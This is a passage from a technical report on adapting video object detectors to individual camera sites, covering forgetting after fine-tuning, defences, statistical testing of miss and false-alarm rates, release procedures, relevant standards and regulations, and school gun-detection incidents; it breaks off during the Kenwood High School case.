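An updated detector can pass every check on its site's video and still have lost abilities it had before. It can get worse at detecting objects the site never labelled, such as dogs or pallets. It can also get worse at detecting people, the class the alarm is meant for, when they look different from those in the site's footage.

### How narrow training reaches other objects

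A detector does not keep separate weights for each class. The same early filters respond to the edges of people, bicycles and dogs, and later layers combine their outputs. In a last layer like the one in the hard-negative example, training on site images that changes the weights by Δw also changes the raw score z of any other object. If that object's features are f, the change is

Δz = Δw · f.

Each training step moves the weights along the features of the site images. Δz is therefore guaranteed to be zero only if the other object's features are orthogonal to those of every site image, meaning that their dot product is zero. Otherwise the object's score can rise or fall, and the site loss does not measure the change because no such object appears in the site images. Changes to earlier layers also alter f.

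Many convolutional networks also store feature statistics that training updates separately from the weights. Batch normalization rescales each feature x to γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned weights, and μ and σ are running estimates of the feature's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the source images, but a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at a dim site. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the source statistics rescale an object's value of 3 to (3 − 2)/1 = 1. If adaptation replaces them with the site's statistics, the same value becomes (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4, which may be far outside the range the next layer learned to handle.

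If each batch replaces 10% of the running estimate, only 0.5% of the source value remains after 50 batches. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, because μ and σ keep updating unless the developer stops them too. Bui, Moon and colleagues found this fault in their own test software, which was changing every running estimate in a backbone they had meant to freeze (*Losing the name before the box*, 2026).

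### Objects the site never labelled

Bui and colleagues at the Korea Electronics Technology Institute fine-tuned four detectors on narrow datasets and measured how much performance each lost. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, YOLOX, RF-DETR and OWLv2, which accepts class names as text. The datasets showed tabletop objects, car parts and damage, and blood cells. Each had 247 images, 185 of them for training.

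They then ran the detectors on 4,877 COCO photographs containing 21,861 objects whose classes were in none of the three new vocabularies. They counted an object as covered if any of the detector's 300 top-ranked candidate boxes overlapped it closely enough, whatever class the detector gave the box. Coverage is the share of objects that were covered. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage each detector lost after they trained all its layers.

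| Detector | Tabletop, IoU 0.5 | Tabletop, IoU 0.7 | Car parts, IoU 0.5 | Car parts, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 9.96 | 17.67 | 16.39 | 30.08 |
| OWLv2 | 19.96 | 52.24 | not trained | not trained |
| RF-DETR | 1.29 | 5.12 | 5.86 | 12.00 |
| YOLOX | 9.74 | 12.87 | 17.95 | 23.79 |

YOLOX had the largest loss, 63.35 points at an IoU of 0.7, after training on blood cells. Accuracy on the new task rose in all these cases. For example, OWLv2's mAP on tabletop images rose from 63.79 to 79.77, while its coverage of the other objects at an IoU of 0.7 fell from 90.06% to 37.82%.

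Fine-tuning damaged OWLv2's ability to name objects much more than its ability to locate them. Its AP on the omitted classes fell from 55.64 to 7.17, a loss of 87%, while its coverage at an IoU of 0.5 fell only from 97.96% to 78.00%. An operator who fine-tunes such a detector to find people and later types in "dog" may therefore get much worse results than the original detector would have given. The other three detectors could not be compared this way because their new output layers lacked the old class names.

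YOLOX still produced most of the lost boxes but ranked them lower. When Bui and colleagues counted all 8,400 candidates instead of the top 300, the two losses at an IoU of 0.5 shrank from 10.50 to 0.82 points and from 17.82 to 2.36 points. At an IoU of 0.7, between a third and a half of the loss remained because the boxes had moved.

A test set from the site contains none of these objects, so no score calculated on it can measure the loss. Two versions of YOLOX had the same mAP on car parts, 18.16, but at an IoU of 0.7 one covered 61.13% of the omitted objects and the other covered 72.50%. Choosing the version with the higher site accuracy can even increase the loss. Among pairs of fine-tuned YOLOX detectors, the more accurate one also had better coverage in only 12% to 21% of cases, because training more layers raised accuracy and lowered coverage.

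Training can teach the network to treat unlabelled objects in the new images as background, but this seems to explain only a small part of the damage. Bui and colleagues blocked this effect by ignoring background regions that the original detector had scored highly as objects. That recovered 4.6% to 15.7% of the loss at an IoU of 0.5, or up to 23.0% when they also blocked the effect in the second stage of Faster R-CNN. Labelling every object in the site's footage would therefore probably not prevent most of the damage.

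These losses affect objects that are not on the site's list of classes. They do not show that a detector fine-tuned on a site's people will miss more people there. Losing the ability to detect suitcases may not matter for an intruder alarm, but a system that looks for obstacles on a track must find objects that nobody listed.

However, the same experiment suggests that adaptation can also make detectors worse at boxing listed classes outside the setting they trained in. The COCO photographs included 2,225 objects from classes in the tabletop vocabulary. At an IoU of 0.7, coverage of these objects fell from 84.00% to 71.59% for Faster R-CNN, from 91.19% to 48.99% for OWLv2, from 91.64% to 87.63% for RF-DETR and from 80.18% to 70.08% for YOLOX.

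### Mixing the old weights back in

Bui and colleagues recovered part of the lost coverage without further training, by averaging the old and new networks:

θ_mixed = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new

With α = 0.25, a weight that fine-tuning had changed from 0.8 to 0.4 becomes 0.5. The formula also applies to the running estimates μ and σ. New output layers have no old counterpart, so they stay as they are.

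They tested this on Faster R-CNN, RF-DETR and YOLOX, each with the tabletop and car-part datasets. Coverage rose in all six cases. Site accuracy fell by at most 2.47 points, and by less than one point in four of the cases. Larger values of α severely degraded the detector. YOLOX's mAP on tabletop images fell from 79.98 at α = 0.25 to 66.61 at 0.5 and 24.18 at 0.75.

Although there are few running estimates, mixing them accounted for about a third of the coverage recovered in YOLOX after training on car parts and over half after training on tabletop images. Researchers in domain adaptation usually recommend recalculating these estimates from the new site's images. When Bui and colleagues did that instead of mixing them, site accuracy was about the same, but coverage at an IoU of 0.5 was 2.24 to 3.48 points lower.

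Mixing repairs only part of the damage, and the researchers did not report results of the repair for OWLv2, which had lost the most on tabletop images. The best α also depends on how much site accuracy an operator will give up. Their selection rule gave an average α of 0.15 when the allowed loss was a quarter of a point and 0.36 when it was five points. They did not test whether mixing changes false alarms or misses at a fixed threshold, so a site would have to recheck its threshold after mixing.

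The main coverage figures also leave out objects smaller than 1,024 square pixels, such as the person at 40 metres in the earlier example. One fine-tuned RF-DETR lost 1.73 points of coverage on objects above that size but 13.10 points on those below 256 square pixels.

### When the target class gets worse

Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on the target classes, even on images similar to the training set. Bui and colleagues built a fourth dataset from 247 PASCAL VOC photographs, with 20 classes the original detector already knew. Fine-tuning lowered its mAP on the held-out photographs from 74.20 to 55.30. One fine-tuned version scored 99.21 on its own training images, so it had largely memorized them. The training set had only 404 boxes, about 20 per class, too few to improve on what the detector had learned before. A general person detector fine-tuned on a few dozen boxes from a new camera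 could lose accuracy in the same way.

Hard-negative training can also make a detector miss real targets. *What's in the Black Box?*, a 2022 study of missed detections, found that in most misses the classifier had failed to tell the object from the background. Training on false alarms moves the boundary between the two. In the earlier calculation, lowering the umbrella handle's score pushed the score of a similar-looking gun below the threshold.

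In *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU* (2018), Kozlov and Osokin at Intel describe a detector for car cameras that mistook poles and tree trunks for pedestrians. They collected frames that showed such objects but no pedestrians or vehicles, kept those with a false detection scoring above 0.3, and used them to train the detector for five more passes. False positives fell, but so did overall accuracy. They suspected that the network was learning to filter out false positives instead of to detect pedestrians well.

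Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, eliminated the loss of accuracy. With the threshold set to allow 0.1 false positives per image, the miss rate fell from 24% to 14%. Hard negatives can reduce misses at a given false-positive rate if the training steps are small enough. But at 5 frames a second, 0.1 false positives per image would still give 43,200 false detections per camera per day, so the result doesn't show what happens at the much stricter settings an alarm needs.

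Too many empty images in a training set can lower recall, and the limit seems to depend on the data. In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*, Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025) varied the share of empty images from 0% to 40% for two cameras beside a river near Strasbourg. Empty images helped up to a share of about 20%, but beyond that the detector missed more real objects. All the images with debris came from one day in March and the empty ones from two days in February, so the network may partly have learned to recognize the light on those days.

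In contrast, raising the share from 10% to 20% in *YOLO-LAN* (2025), which detects polyps in medical images, increased recall from 85.1% to 95.1% on one dataset and from 92.9% to 95.7% on another. Precision fell slightly on the first dataset and rose on the second. Training only on empty images is riskier. *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection* (2020) reports a small experiment in which the network degenerated rapidly, probably because some of the supposedly empty images contained unlabelled objects.

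The evidence is weaker for weapon detection. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* trained partly on images without weapons and reached a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2%. The paper attributes the high precision to those images, but without a second detector trained only on images with weapons, nobody can tell whether the weapon-free images also caused some of the misses.

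This problem is especially difficult for smoke detectors. Sandireddy's highest-scoring false alarms included a forest in fog and clouds over mountains, and his detectors most often missed fires that showed only smoke. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023) suggests that its detector may have had few misses because it was trained on many backgrounds that look like smoke, but the paper does not test this.

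Some of Sandireddy's apparent false alarms from fixed hillside cameras were small spots near the horizon, and he could not rule out that they were unlabelled distant smoke. An operator who added such frames as hard negatives could teach the detector to ignore the first sign of a fire. Watching the next half hour of video before labelling the frame would often show whether the spot was smoke.

### Changes of season, camera position and layout

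An adapted detector can also lose the target class when the site changes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, studied a similar problem by keeping the classes fixed and changing the kind of image. They fine-tuned a detector on photographs, then clip art, watercolours and comics, and in another series on a large collection of street images, then Cityscapes, then Cityscapes with rain. When they trained the whole network or only its backbone, the share of objects it could locate fell sharply on every kind of image except the latest. Photographs and comics differ far more than two seasons at one site, so the drops between seasons would probably be smaller.

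The earlier summer-to-winter test provides more direct, though limited, evidence that adaptation can do harm. More than half of the detectors that adaptation had improved in summer did worse in winter than the unadapted ones.

Much site adaptation assumes that the camera will not move. *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics* (2021) builds a separate model for each camera and states that its whole approach depends on the camera staying still. *A Dataset for Developing and Benchmarking Active Vision* (2017) found that even the smallest camera movement it tested changed an indoor detector's scores, though moving 30 centimetres changed them little more than moving 10 or 20. That detector had not been adapted to a fixed view, and such adaptation could make a detector more sensitive to camera movement.

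No published study appears to have measured a site-adapted detector before and after someone moved its camera or rearranged the room. The closest result is from the Swiss heron cameras, where fine-tuning on one camera made the detector miss more herons at the others. Those cameras stood in different places, which is a bigger change than a knocked bracket or a new shelf. Until someone tests smaller changes, an operator should treat a moved camera as a new one and check it again.

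### What the defences cost

Developers can try to preserve old abilities during training, restore them afterwards or keep the old detector running.

| Defence | What it needs | Extra computing in operation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-data replay | Stored source images and permission to use them | None | Protects only what those images show |
| Frozen layers | Nothing, and training is faster | None | May limit adaptation or even increase forgetting |
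| Smaller training steps | A few trial runs | None | Slower adaptation |
| Weight averaging | The old weights and a few minutes | None | Some loss of site accuracy |
| Old model in parallel | The old weights | Up to double | Brings back the old false alarms |

Replay, which mixes source images into the training batches, can work with only part of the source collection. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that stored 150 images of each kind. At the end of the picture series, its mAP averaged 57.5 over all four kinds, compared with 49.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the street series, with 200 stored images of each kind, it averaged 51.5, compared with 43.6 for fine-tuning. Such a small set takes up little space, but a vendor may still refuse to release it. Bui and colleagues found that replay followed by weight averaging preserved coverage better than averaging alone.

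Another method, distillation, needs no stored images because it trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs on the new images. In the same comparison, distillation raised the average only from 49.5 to 53.2 on pictures and from 43.6 to 44.1 on streets. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found distillation competitive for detectors that learn new classes, and suggests it is particularly useful for preserving the ability to locate objects.

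Freezing layers takes the fewest resources but has the least predictable effect. Training only OWLv2's output layers reduced coverage at an IoU of 0.7 by 0.70 points, compared with 52.24 points when the whole model was trained. On car parts, Faster R-CNN lost more with its backbone frozen (36.98 points) than with all its layers trained (30.08 points). In Zhang and colleagues' results, leaving the backbone unchanged lowered the final average on pictures from 49.5 to 44.2 but raised it on streets from 43.6 to 48.0.

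Gandhi and Gandhi report no forgetting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025). They fine-tuned a small YOLOv8 on six kinds of fruit, and training more layers raised its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.675 to 0.773. Its mAP on COCO was 0.367 however many layers they trained. However, they measured the COCO score on a merged network that kept the original COCO output layers. Identical scores after retraining up to 13 layers suggest that the COCO predictions may not have passed through the retrained layers. If so, the test could not have detected forgetting.

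Kozlov and Osokin found that smaller training steps helped. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) likewise found that a higher learning rate, which makes the steps larger, worsened forgetting in networks that label pixels instead of drawing boxes. A related defence penalises moving the weights far from their old values. Bui and colleagues compared this penalty with weight averaging at equal site accuracy. The penalty did better in 22 of 24 tests on Faster R-CNN but worse in all 24 on YOLOX.

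Zhang and colleagues' own method keeps the old weights W₀ and adds a small correction for each new kind of image:

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …

Each product BA has the same size as W₀ but is determined by far fewer adjustable numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ has a million weights, while A and B together have 32,000 at the setting used. Training changes only the newest pair and removes the part of each step that points along directions the earlier kinds of image are estimated to use. This keeps Δw · f small for old objects.

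The final averages were 65.2 on pictures and 58.2 on streets, the best in the comparison apart from an upper bound. The projection made training only 0.02% longer. After training, the corrections merge into W, so the detector runs no slower. But the network is large and took 0.13 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, barely fast enough for one camera at 5 frames a second.

Weight averaging also works over repeated updates. *DuET* (2025) merges the weights of successive detectors without storing images. Its tests added new classes along with new kinds of image, and merging raised the average retention score for earlier tasks from 24.75% to 75.00%.

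Of these defences, only running the old model beside the new one preserves every old ability, because the old weights don't change. But if either model can raise an alarm, the site gets the false alarms of both. An old model with 10 a day and a new one with 1 would give up to 11, which cancels the benefit of adapting. The operator can instead give the old model a higher threshold, or only log its disagreements with the new one for someone to review. Running the old model on one frame a second while the new one runs on five adds about 20% to the computing, but risks missing objects that appear briefly.

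### Contaminated training data

When a site trains a detector on its own footage, anyone who can appear on camera, edit the labels or access the stored video has some influence over the next version. An attacker could use this to cause false alarms or make the detector ignore something it should report. Self-training is more vulnerable than labelled training because no person checks each label, and it would reinforce planted errors in the same way it reinforces accidental ones. Ordinary test footage may not reveal the change, since it is unlikely to contain the case the attacker chose. Operators can restrict who may alter footage and labels, record where each training image came from, and limit how much any one camera or day contributes. They can also have a person check a sample of the labels and test every new version on a fixed set of images collected elsewhere. If they keep earlier weights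 and training sets, they can return to a version from before the contamination.

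## Testing whether an adapted detector is reliable

Adaptation can reduce a site's false alarms while increasing its missed detections, so an operator has to test for both before relying on a new version. Testing for missed detections takes much longer because it requires a real or staged event in view, while false alarms can be counted whenever the yard is empty.

### How many events a claim needs

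Suppose a detector misses a share p of events, and that events are independent. The probability that it catches all of n events is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p needs enough events that a detector with a miss rate of exactly p would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

For p = 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the test needs 59 events. If the detector misses one event, the tester also has to count the probability of exactly one miss, and the condition becomes

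(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The last two columns of the table show how long it takes to collect enough events for a test with no misses, first from real intruders at a yard that gets two a week, and then from staged events that take two minutes each.

| Claim: miss rate below | Events needed, no misses | Events needed, one miss | Waiting for real events | Staging them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
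| 5% | 59 | 93 | 30 weeks | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 2.9 years | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 29 years | 100 hours |

One miss in 59 events supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 7.8%. The tester also has to fix the number of events in advance. If a tester plans 59 events, sees one miss and extends the test to 93, a detector with a 5% miss rate gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%.

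A good detector with a true miss rate of 1% will fail the shorter test 45% of the time, because it will miss at least one of the 59 events. It would fail a test of 93 events with one miss allowed only 24% of the time, so the longer test is usually worth the extra hour of staging.

### What counts as one event

One person's walk through the camera's view counts as one event, whether the detector responds to one frame or to all of them. At 5 frames a second, a 12-second walk produces 60 frames, but they all show the same person in the same clothes and light. If each frame counted as an event, one successful walk would be enough to claim a miss rate below 5%.

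Several walks by one actor also partly repeat each other. Survey statisticians correct for this overlap by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of walks per actor and ρ is the correlation between the results of two walks by the same actor. Sixty walks by six people, with ρ = 0.3, count as about 60 / 3.7 = 16 independent events. If the detector misses none of them, the test supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 17%. The tester cannot estimate ρ from a test without misses, so adding actors is safer than adding walks per actor.

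### False alarms take days, misses take staging

If false alarms occur independently at a rate of r per camera-day, the probability of seeing none in T camera-days is e^(−rT). That probability falls to 5% when rT is about 3, which gives the upper limit of 3/T from the first section. The limit rises to about 4.7/T with one false alarm and 6.3/T with two.

Three camera-days without a false alarm therefore support a claim of fewer than one per camera-day. Ten cameras collect that much video in just over seven hours, but a test on a single weekday afternoon would miss reflections that appear only on sunny mornings and cleaners who come only on weekends. A week of video from ten cameras covers both if at least one morning is sunny. It also gives 70 camera-days, enough to support a claim of fewer than one false alarm per camera every 23 days if none occurs.

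No such shortcut exists for measuring how often a detector misses rare events. In the earlier example of a gun that comes into view once every 100 days across 7,000 cameras, collecting 59 real events would take 16 years. Colleagues can stage 59 events in an afternoon, but the claim then covers only events like the staged ones. For example, a detector that catches all 59 staged climbs over a fence in daylight may still miss a burglar who crawls under it.

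### When earlier results still apply

A test result applies only to the combination of weights, threshold, alarm rule and camera that was tested. New weights can change any score, so both false alarms and missed detections must be tested again after each model update. Some smaller changes require retesting only one of them. For example, if a single detection is enough to trigger an alarm, raising the threshold can only remove alarms, so the earlier limit on false alarms still holds and only missed detections need retesting.

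| Change | Limit on false alarms | Limit on misses | How to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold or new ignored zone | Still holds | Reopened | Apply the new setting to stored detections of test events |
| Lower threshold | Reopened | Still holds | Apply the new setting to stored detections from ordinary days |
| New weights | Reopened | Reopened | Replay stored video of both kinds |
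| Moved camera, new lens or new firmware | Reopened | Reopened | Record and stage again |

These rules assume that the site itself has not changed. A result from July can lapse in January although nobody has touched the system.

Storing the video of staged events saves a lot of work, because a new version of the detector can process all 59 in minutes. Comparing two versions on the same video also takes fewer events than establishing how reliable one version is on its own. Suppose the new version misses five events that the old one caught and catches none that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either version, and all five would favour the old one only once in 32 times.

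Recorded events stop being a reliable test if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions each miss 5% of events, so that each has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-event test. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 63%. Similar versions tend to miss the same events, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 4.8%. Developers should reserve some staged events for the final test and record new ones from time to time.

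### What pooling across sites assumes

A vendor with ten customers could stage six events at each customer's site and reach 60 in a single day. If the detector catches them all, its miss rate averaged over the ten sites is below 5% with 95% confidence. The miss rate at any single site is much less certain, because six successes alone are compatible with a rate of up to 39%. An operator whose cameras hang higher than those at the other sites can't rely on the average.

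If each site has its own adapted weights, the pooled test result describes the vendor's adaptation procedure rather than any single detector. The evidence that the procedure will work at an eleventh site therefore depends on the number of sites tested, not the number of events. If it worked at all ten, it could still fail at up to 26% of all sites, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that it fails at fewer than 5% would require 59 sites with no failures. Both figures assume that the tested sites are a random sample of the ones the vendor will serve, but customers who volunteer for a trial may have newer cameras or tidier yards than the rest.

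Pooling across sites is more justified for a software fault that all sites share, such as a version that stops detecting people in wheelchairs. It is least justified for false alarms, which often come from a single object found at only one site.

### A release procedure

The developer should first test a new version on a fixed regression set, a collection of images and clips with known answers that is never used for training. The set should include scenes from other places, old false alarms, events that earlier versions missed, and objects that the system must find but that rarely appear at the site. This test takes minutes and can catch the forgetting described in the previous section. If the new version misses something that the current one finds, the developer should find out why before going further.

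The second test uses ordinary footage from the site, recorded after the last training image. It measures false alarms and, where people or vehicles appear every day, missed detections. The operator should choose the threshold on part of this footage and use the rest to measure how the detector performs at that threshold.

The next step is to stage events across different cameras and lighting conditions. Six cameras and three kinds of light (day, dusk and infrared at night) make 18 combinations, so 59 events allow about three for each. Detecting all three events in one combination is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% for that combination. The test therefore supports a claim about the average miss rate, and a camera that misses most events at night could still pass by luck. If the operator already suspects a weak point, such as distant people after dark, it makes sense to stage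 59 events under those conditions and report the results separately.

The new version can then run on the live video alongside the old one, while the software logs its alarms without sending them to anyone. Staff still get the old version's alarms, so a bad update does no harm during the trial. Suppose that in one week the old version raises 70 alarms and the new one raises 12, with 10 in common. A reviewer checks the 60 alarms that only the old version raised and the 2 that only the new one raised. If 3 of the 60 show real intruders, the new version missed three events that the old one caught. This comparison doesn't reveal intruders that both versions missed.

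Before the release, the operator should write down what will trigger a rollback (a return to the old version). For example, the operator might stage ten events a month and roll back if the detector misses two or more. If the true miss rate were 5%, this rule would trigger a rollback by chance in 8.6% of months, or about once a year. If the miss rate had risen to 30%, the rule would trigger a rollback in 85% of months. The operator can set a similar limit on false alarms, using a weekly count instead of staged events.

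A rollback has to restore the old threshold and alarm rules along with the old weights, because settings chosen for the new model's scores may not suit the old model's. A rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. If someone has knocked the camera sideways, the old version may do just as badly.

### Why the alarm log cannot show misses

Most sites monitor their detector by reviewing its alarms. This measures precision but not recall, because the log contains no missed events. A month with 40 real alarms and 60 false ones has a precision of 40%, but the log would be the same whether 40 events occurred (100% recall) or 400 did (10% recall).

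Changes in alarm counts over time are equally ambiguous. If the number of real alarms drops by half after an update, the site may have had fewer real events, or the detector may be missing more of them.

Reviewing randomly chosen video without alarms can help if missed events are common. If a reviewer watches 299 random minutes without an alarm from a 30-day recording and finds no missed person, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of such minutes contain one. That could still be about 430 of the 43,200 minutes recorded. Reviewing detections just below the threshold finds misses faster, but it cannot find people for whom the detector proposed no box.

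A second record of events is often more useful. Suppose a door sensor registers 50 entries at night and the detector raises an alarm for 30 of them. The detector's estimated recall is 60%, provided people who use that door are about as easy to see as other intruders. Police reports, stock losses and staff complaints can also be used this way, though they cover fewer events. For guns and drownings, no second record contains enough cases, so regular staged events are the only practical check.

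### Performance standards for cameras and pools

Buyers of video analytics long had no standard for comparing products, according to IFSEC Global, a security trade publication. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a voluntary one in February 2026 as part 6 of its 62676 series, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026). The European standards body CENELEC approved it without changes on March 25. CENELEC's members have until April 30, 2027 to adopt it nationally and until April 30, 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

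IEC separates core capabilities, such as classifying an object or detecting that it has stopped, from complex ones, such as recognizing loitering or an intrusion. It also grades the difficulty of the conditions, including night, poor light, camera shake and partly hidden targets. Testers can play recorded footage to a system and compare its alarms with the ground truth, a record of what happens in the footage. The annexes list collections of such footage from China and Korea. IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies.

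Testing on shared footage lets a buyer compare two products under the same conditions, which no site test can do. But the buyer cannot tell from the resulting grade how many false alarms a particular object at their site, such as a coat stand, will cause. If the vendor later fine-tunes the product on the buyer's cameras, the buyer will also be using a different version from the one that was graded.

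ISO 20380, *Public swimming pools* (2017), requires camera systems that look for drowning people to pass tests in the pool where they are installed before they go live. It covers systems in public pools of at least 150 square metres. The supplier must first study the pool, including its lighting, lining and water clarity, and draw a plan of the areas that the cameras do and do not cover. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and left it in force.

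| Requirement | Limit in ISO 20380 |
|---|---|
| Time to alarm | At most 15 seconds after a body or object lies still on the bottom |
| Detection rate | At least 80%, under set lighting |
| False alarms | At most five a day per pool on average, over 30 days of public opening |

A 30-day count of false alarms provides much more data than a short detection test could. A pool exactly at the limit of five false alarms a day would have 150 in that time. If these were independent, the true rate would be below about 5.7 a day with 95% confidence. A detection test with 16 successes in 20 attempts would reach a detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could be as low as 60%.

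In shallow water, the supplier also tests for a predictable false alarm by having a swimmer stand still for 35 to 40 seconds at each of five positions. Few camera sites test their hard negatives this deliberately. However, five positions are a small sample, so a test with no alarms is still compatible with a false-alarm probability of up to 45% per standing swimmer.

What counts as an error depends on the definitions used. ISO counts any motionless solid mass on the bottom as a correct detection, so an alarm for a sunken diving weight is not a false alarm. ISO also acknowledges in the standard that such systems can't detect every drowning, for example when the person floats at or just below the surface. A draft standard, ISO 20288, covers systems that respond earlier. According to ISO, the aim is to recognise involuntary submersion before the victim lies still on the bottom.

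ISO 20380 provides for daily and half-yearly tests after installation. The system must tell staff immediately when its detection performance deteriorates, and show by how much and why. Staff can switch off detection in part of the pool, such as during a rescue drill, but it comes back on automatically after a set time. Other camera sites could apply the same time limit to ignored zones, which otherwise tend to stay in place after the poster or building work that prompted them is gone.

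### Legal rules on changing a model

Medical software has the most developed rules for planned model changes. In the United States, a significant change to an approved device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers can avoid repeated submissions if the agency approves a predetermined change control plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts: a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol must state the acceptance criteria in advance. The 2025 version, now in force, keeps these three parts.

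The 2024 text covers site adaptation. A plan should state whether a change will go to all devices or only to some, for example because of one clinic's characteristics. If a change is local, the plan should also explain which local conditions justify it. Manufacturers should state how often they expect to make updates and whether software or people will make them. FDA suggests fixed limits on the extent of automatic updates.

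FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 text, gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The manufacturer's plan for changing the software allowed retraining to make it faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stayed above a set level. The manufacturer documents and releases any change that meets the plan's criteria, but a change that doesn't will probably need a new submission. These plans are optional, and FDA officials advised manufacturers to contact the agency early about local or automatic changes.

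The FDA advises that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. This is a good test of whether a model works broadly, but it cannot show whether a locally adapted version has improved at its own site. Developers of adapted versions therefore need to test both at other sites and at the adapted site, much as the release procedure uses both a regression set and a test on later data from the site.

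FDA rules do not apply to ordinary security cameras. The EU AI Act covers more kinds of systems, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk ones, which include remote biometric identification, safety components of critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. A detector that draws boxes around people without identifying them will often fall outside these groups, depending on its purpose.

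Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the article sets no maximum miss rate. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Self-training on pseudo-labels creates this kind of feedback loop.

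Under Article 43, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, an exception similar to the American plans. Under Article 25, an operator who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. A site that fine-tunes a high-risk detector outside the provider's plan could therefore become legally responsible for testing it.

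These duties do not yet apply because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

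## The record of gun-detection cameras and other systems in use

For a gun-detection system to help in a shooting, a camera running the detector has to capture the gun, the detector has to score it above the threshold, a reviewer has to accept the alert, and someone has to act on it in time. Suppose the cameras capture 60% of the guns in a building, the detector flags 90% of those, and reviewers accept 95% of the resulting alerts. If these steps are independent, 51% of the guns lead to a confirmed alert. A perfect detector would raise that to 57%, whereas cameras that captured 90% of the guns would raise it to 77%.

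Fine-tuning and threshold changes mainly affect the second step. Some of the best-known failures in American schools happened at other steps, so adapting the detector could not have prevented all of them.

### A gun that no detector saw

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots from a pistol in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The school's cameras were running gun-detection software from Omnilert, but it did not detect the pistol, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*.

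Omnilert told Undark that the location had cameras but the student had not shown the gun in view of any camera running detection. A spokesman for the school district, quoted in Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*, blamed the position of the cameras. If he is right, the school needs to move cameras or buy more. Omnilert's statement doesn't rule out that a camera filmed the gun with detection switched off, and the company has since advised schools to switch it on for every eligible camera where feasible.

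On either account, Antioch was a gap in coverage rather than a missed detection, which in this report requires the gun to be in view. A lower threshold or better training would not have helped. However, this explanation comes from the system's seller and user. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026. The student alleges that the system failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. No court has ruled on these claims.

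Wider coverage also brings more false alarms. If a school runs detection on 40 of its 100 cameras and then adds the other 60, it should expect about two and a half times as many, assuming the new views are no harder than the old ones. Even with all 100 cameras running, the system will miss guns in restrooms, where schools don't put cameras, and guns inside bags.

Timing also limits the benefit. The reported time from capturing an image to dispatching officers is under five seconds, according to Undark. Even then, an alert triggered by the first shot at Antioch would have gone out with only about 12 seconds of shooting left. Police could not have arrived before the shooting ended, although people in other rooms might have had time to lock a door. To give a useful early warning, the system would have had to detect the gun before the student reached the cafeteria.

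### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly carrying a gun, and police arrived with their guns drawn. The table is based on the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

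| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the students' later complaint both put it before. Omnilert also says that staff resolved the alert within moments.

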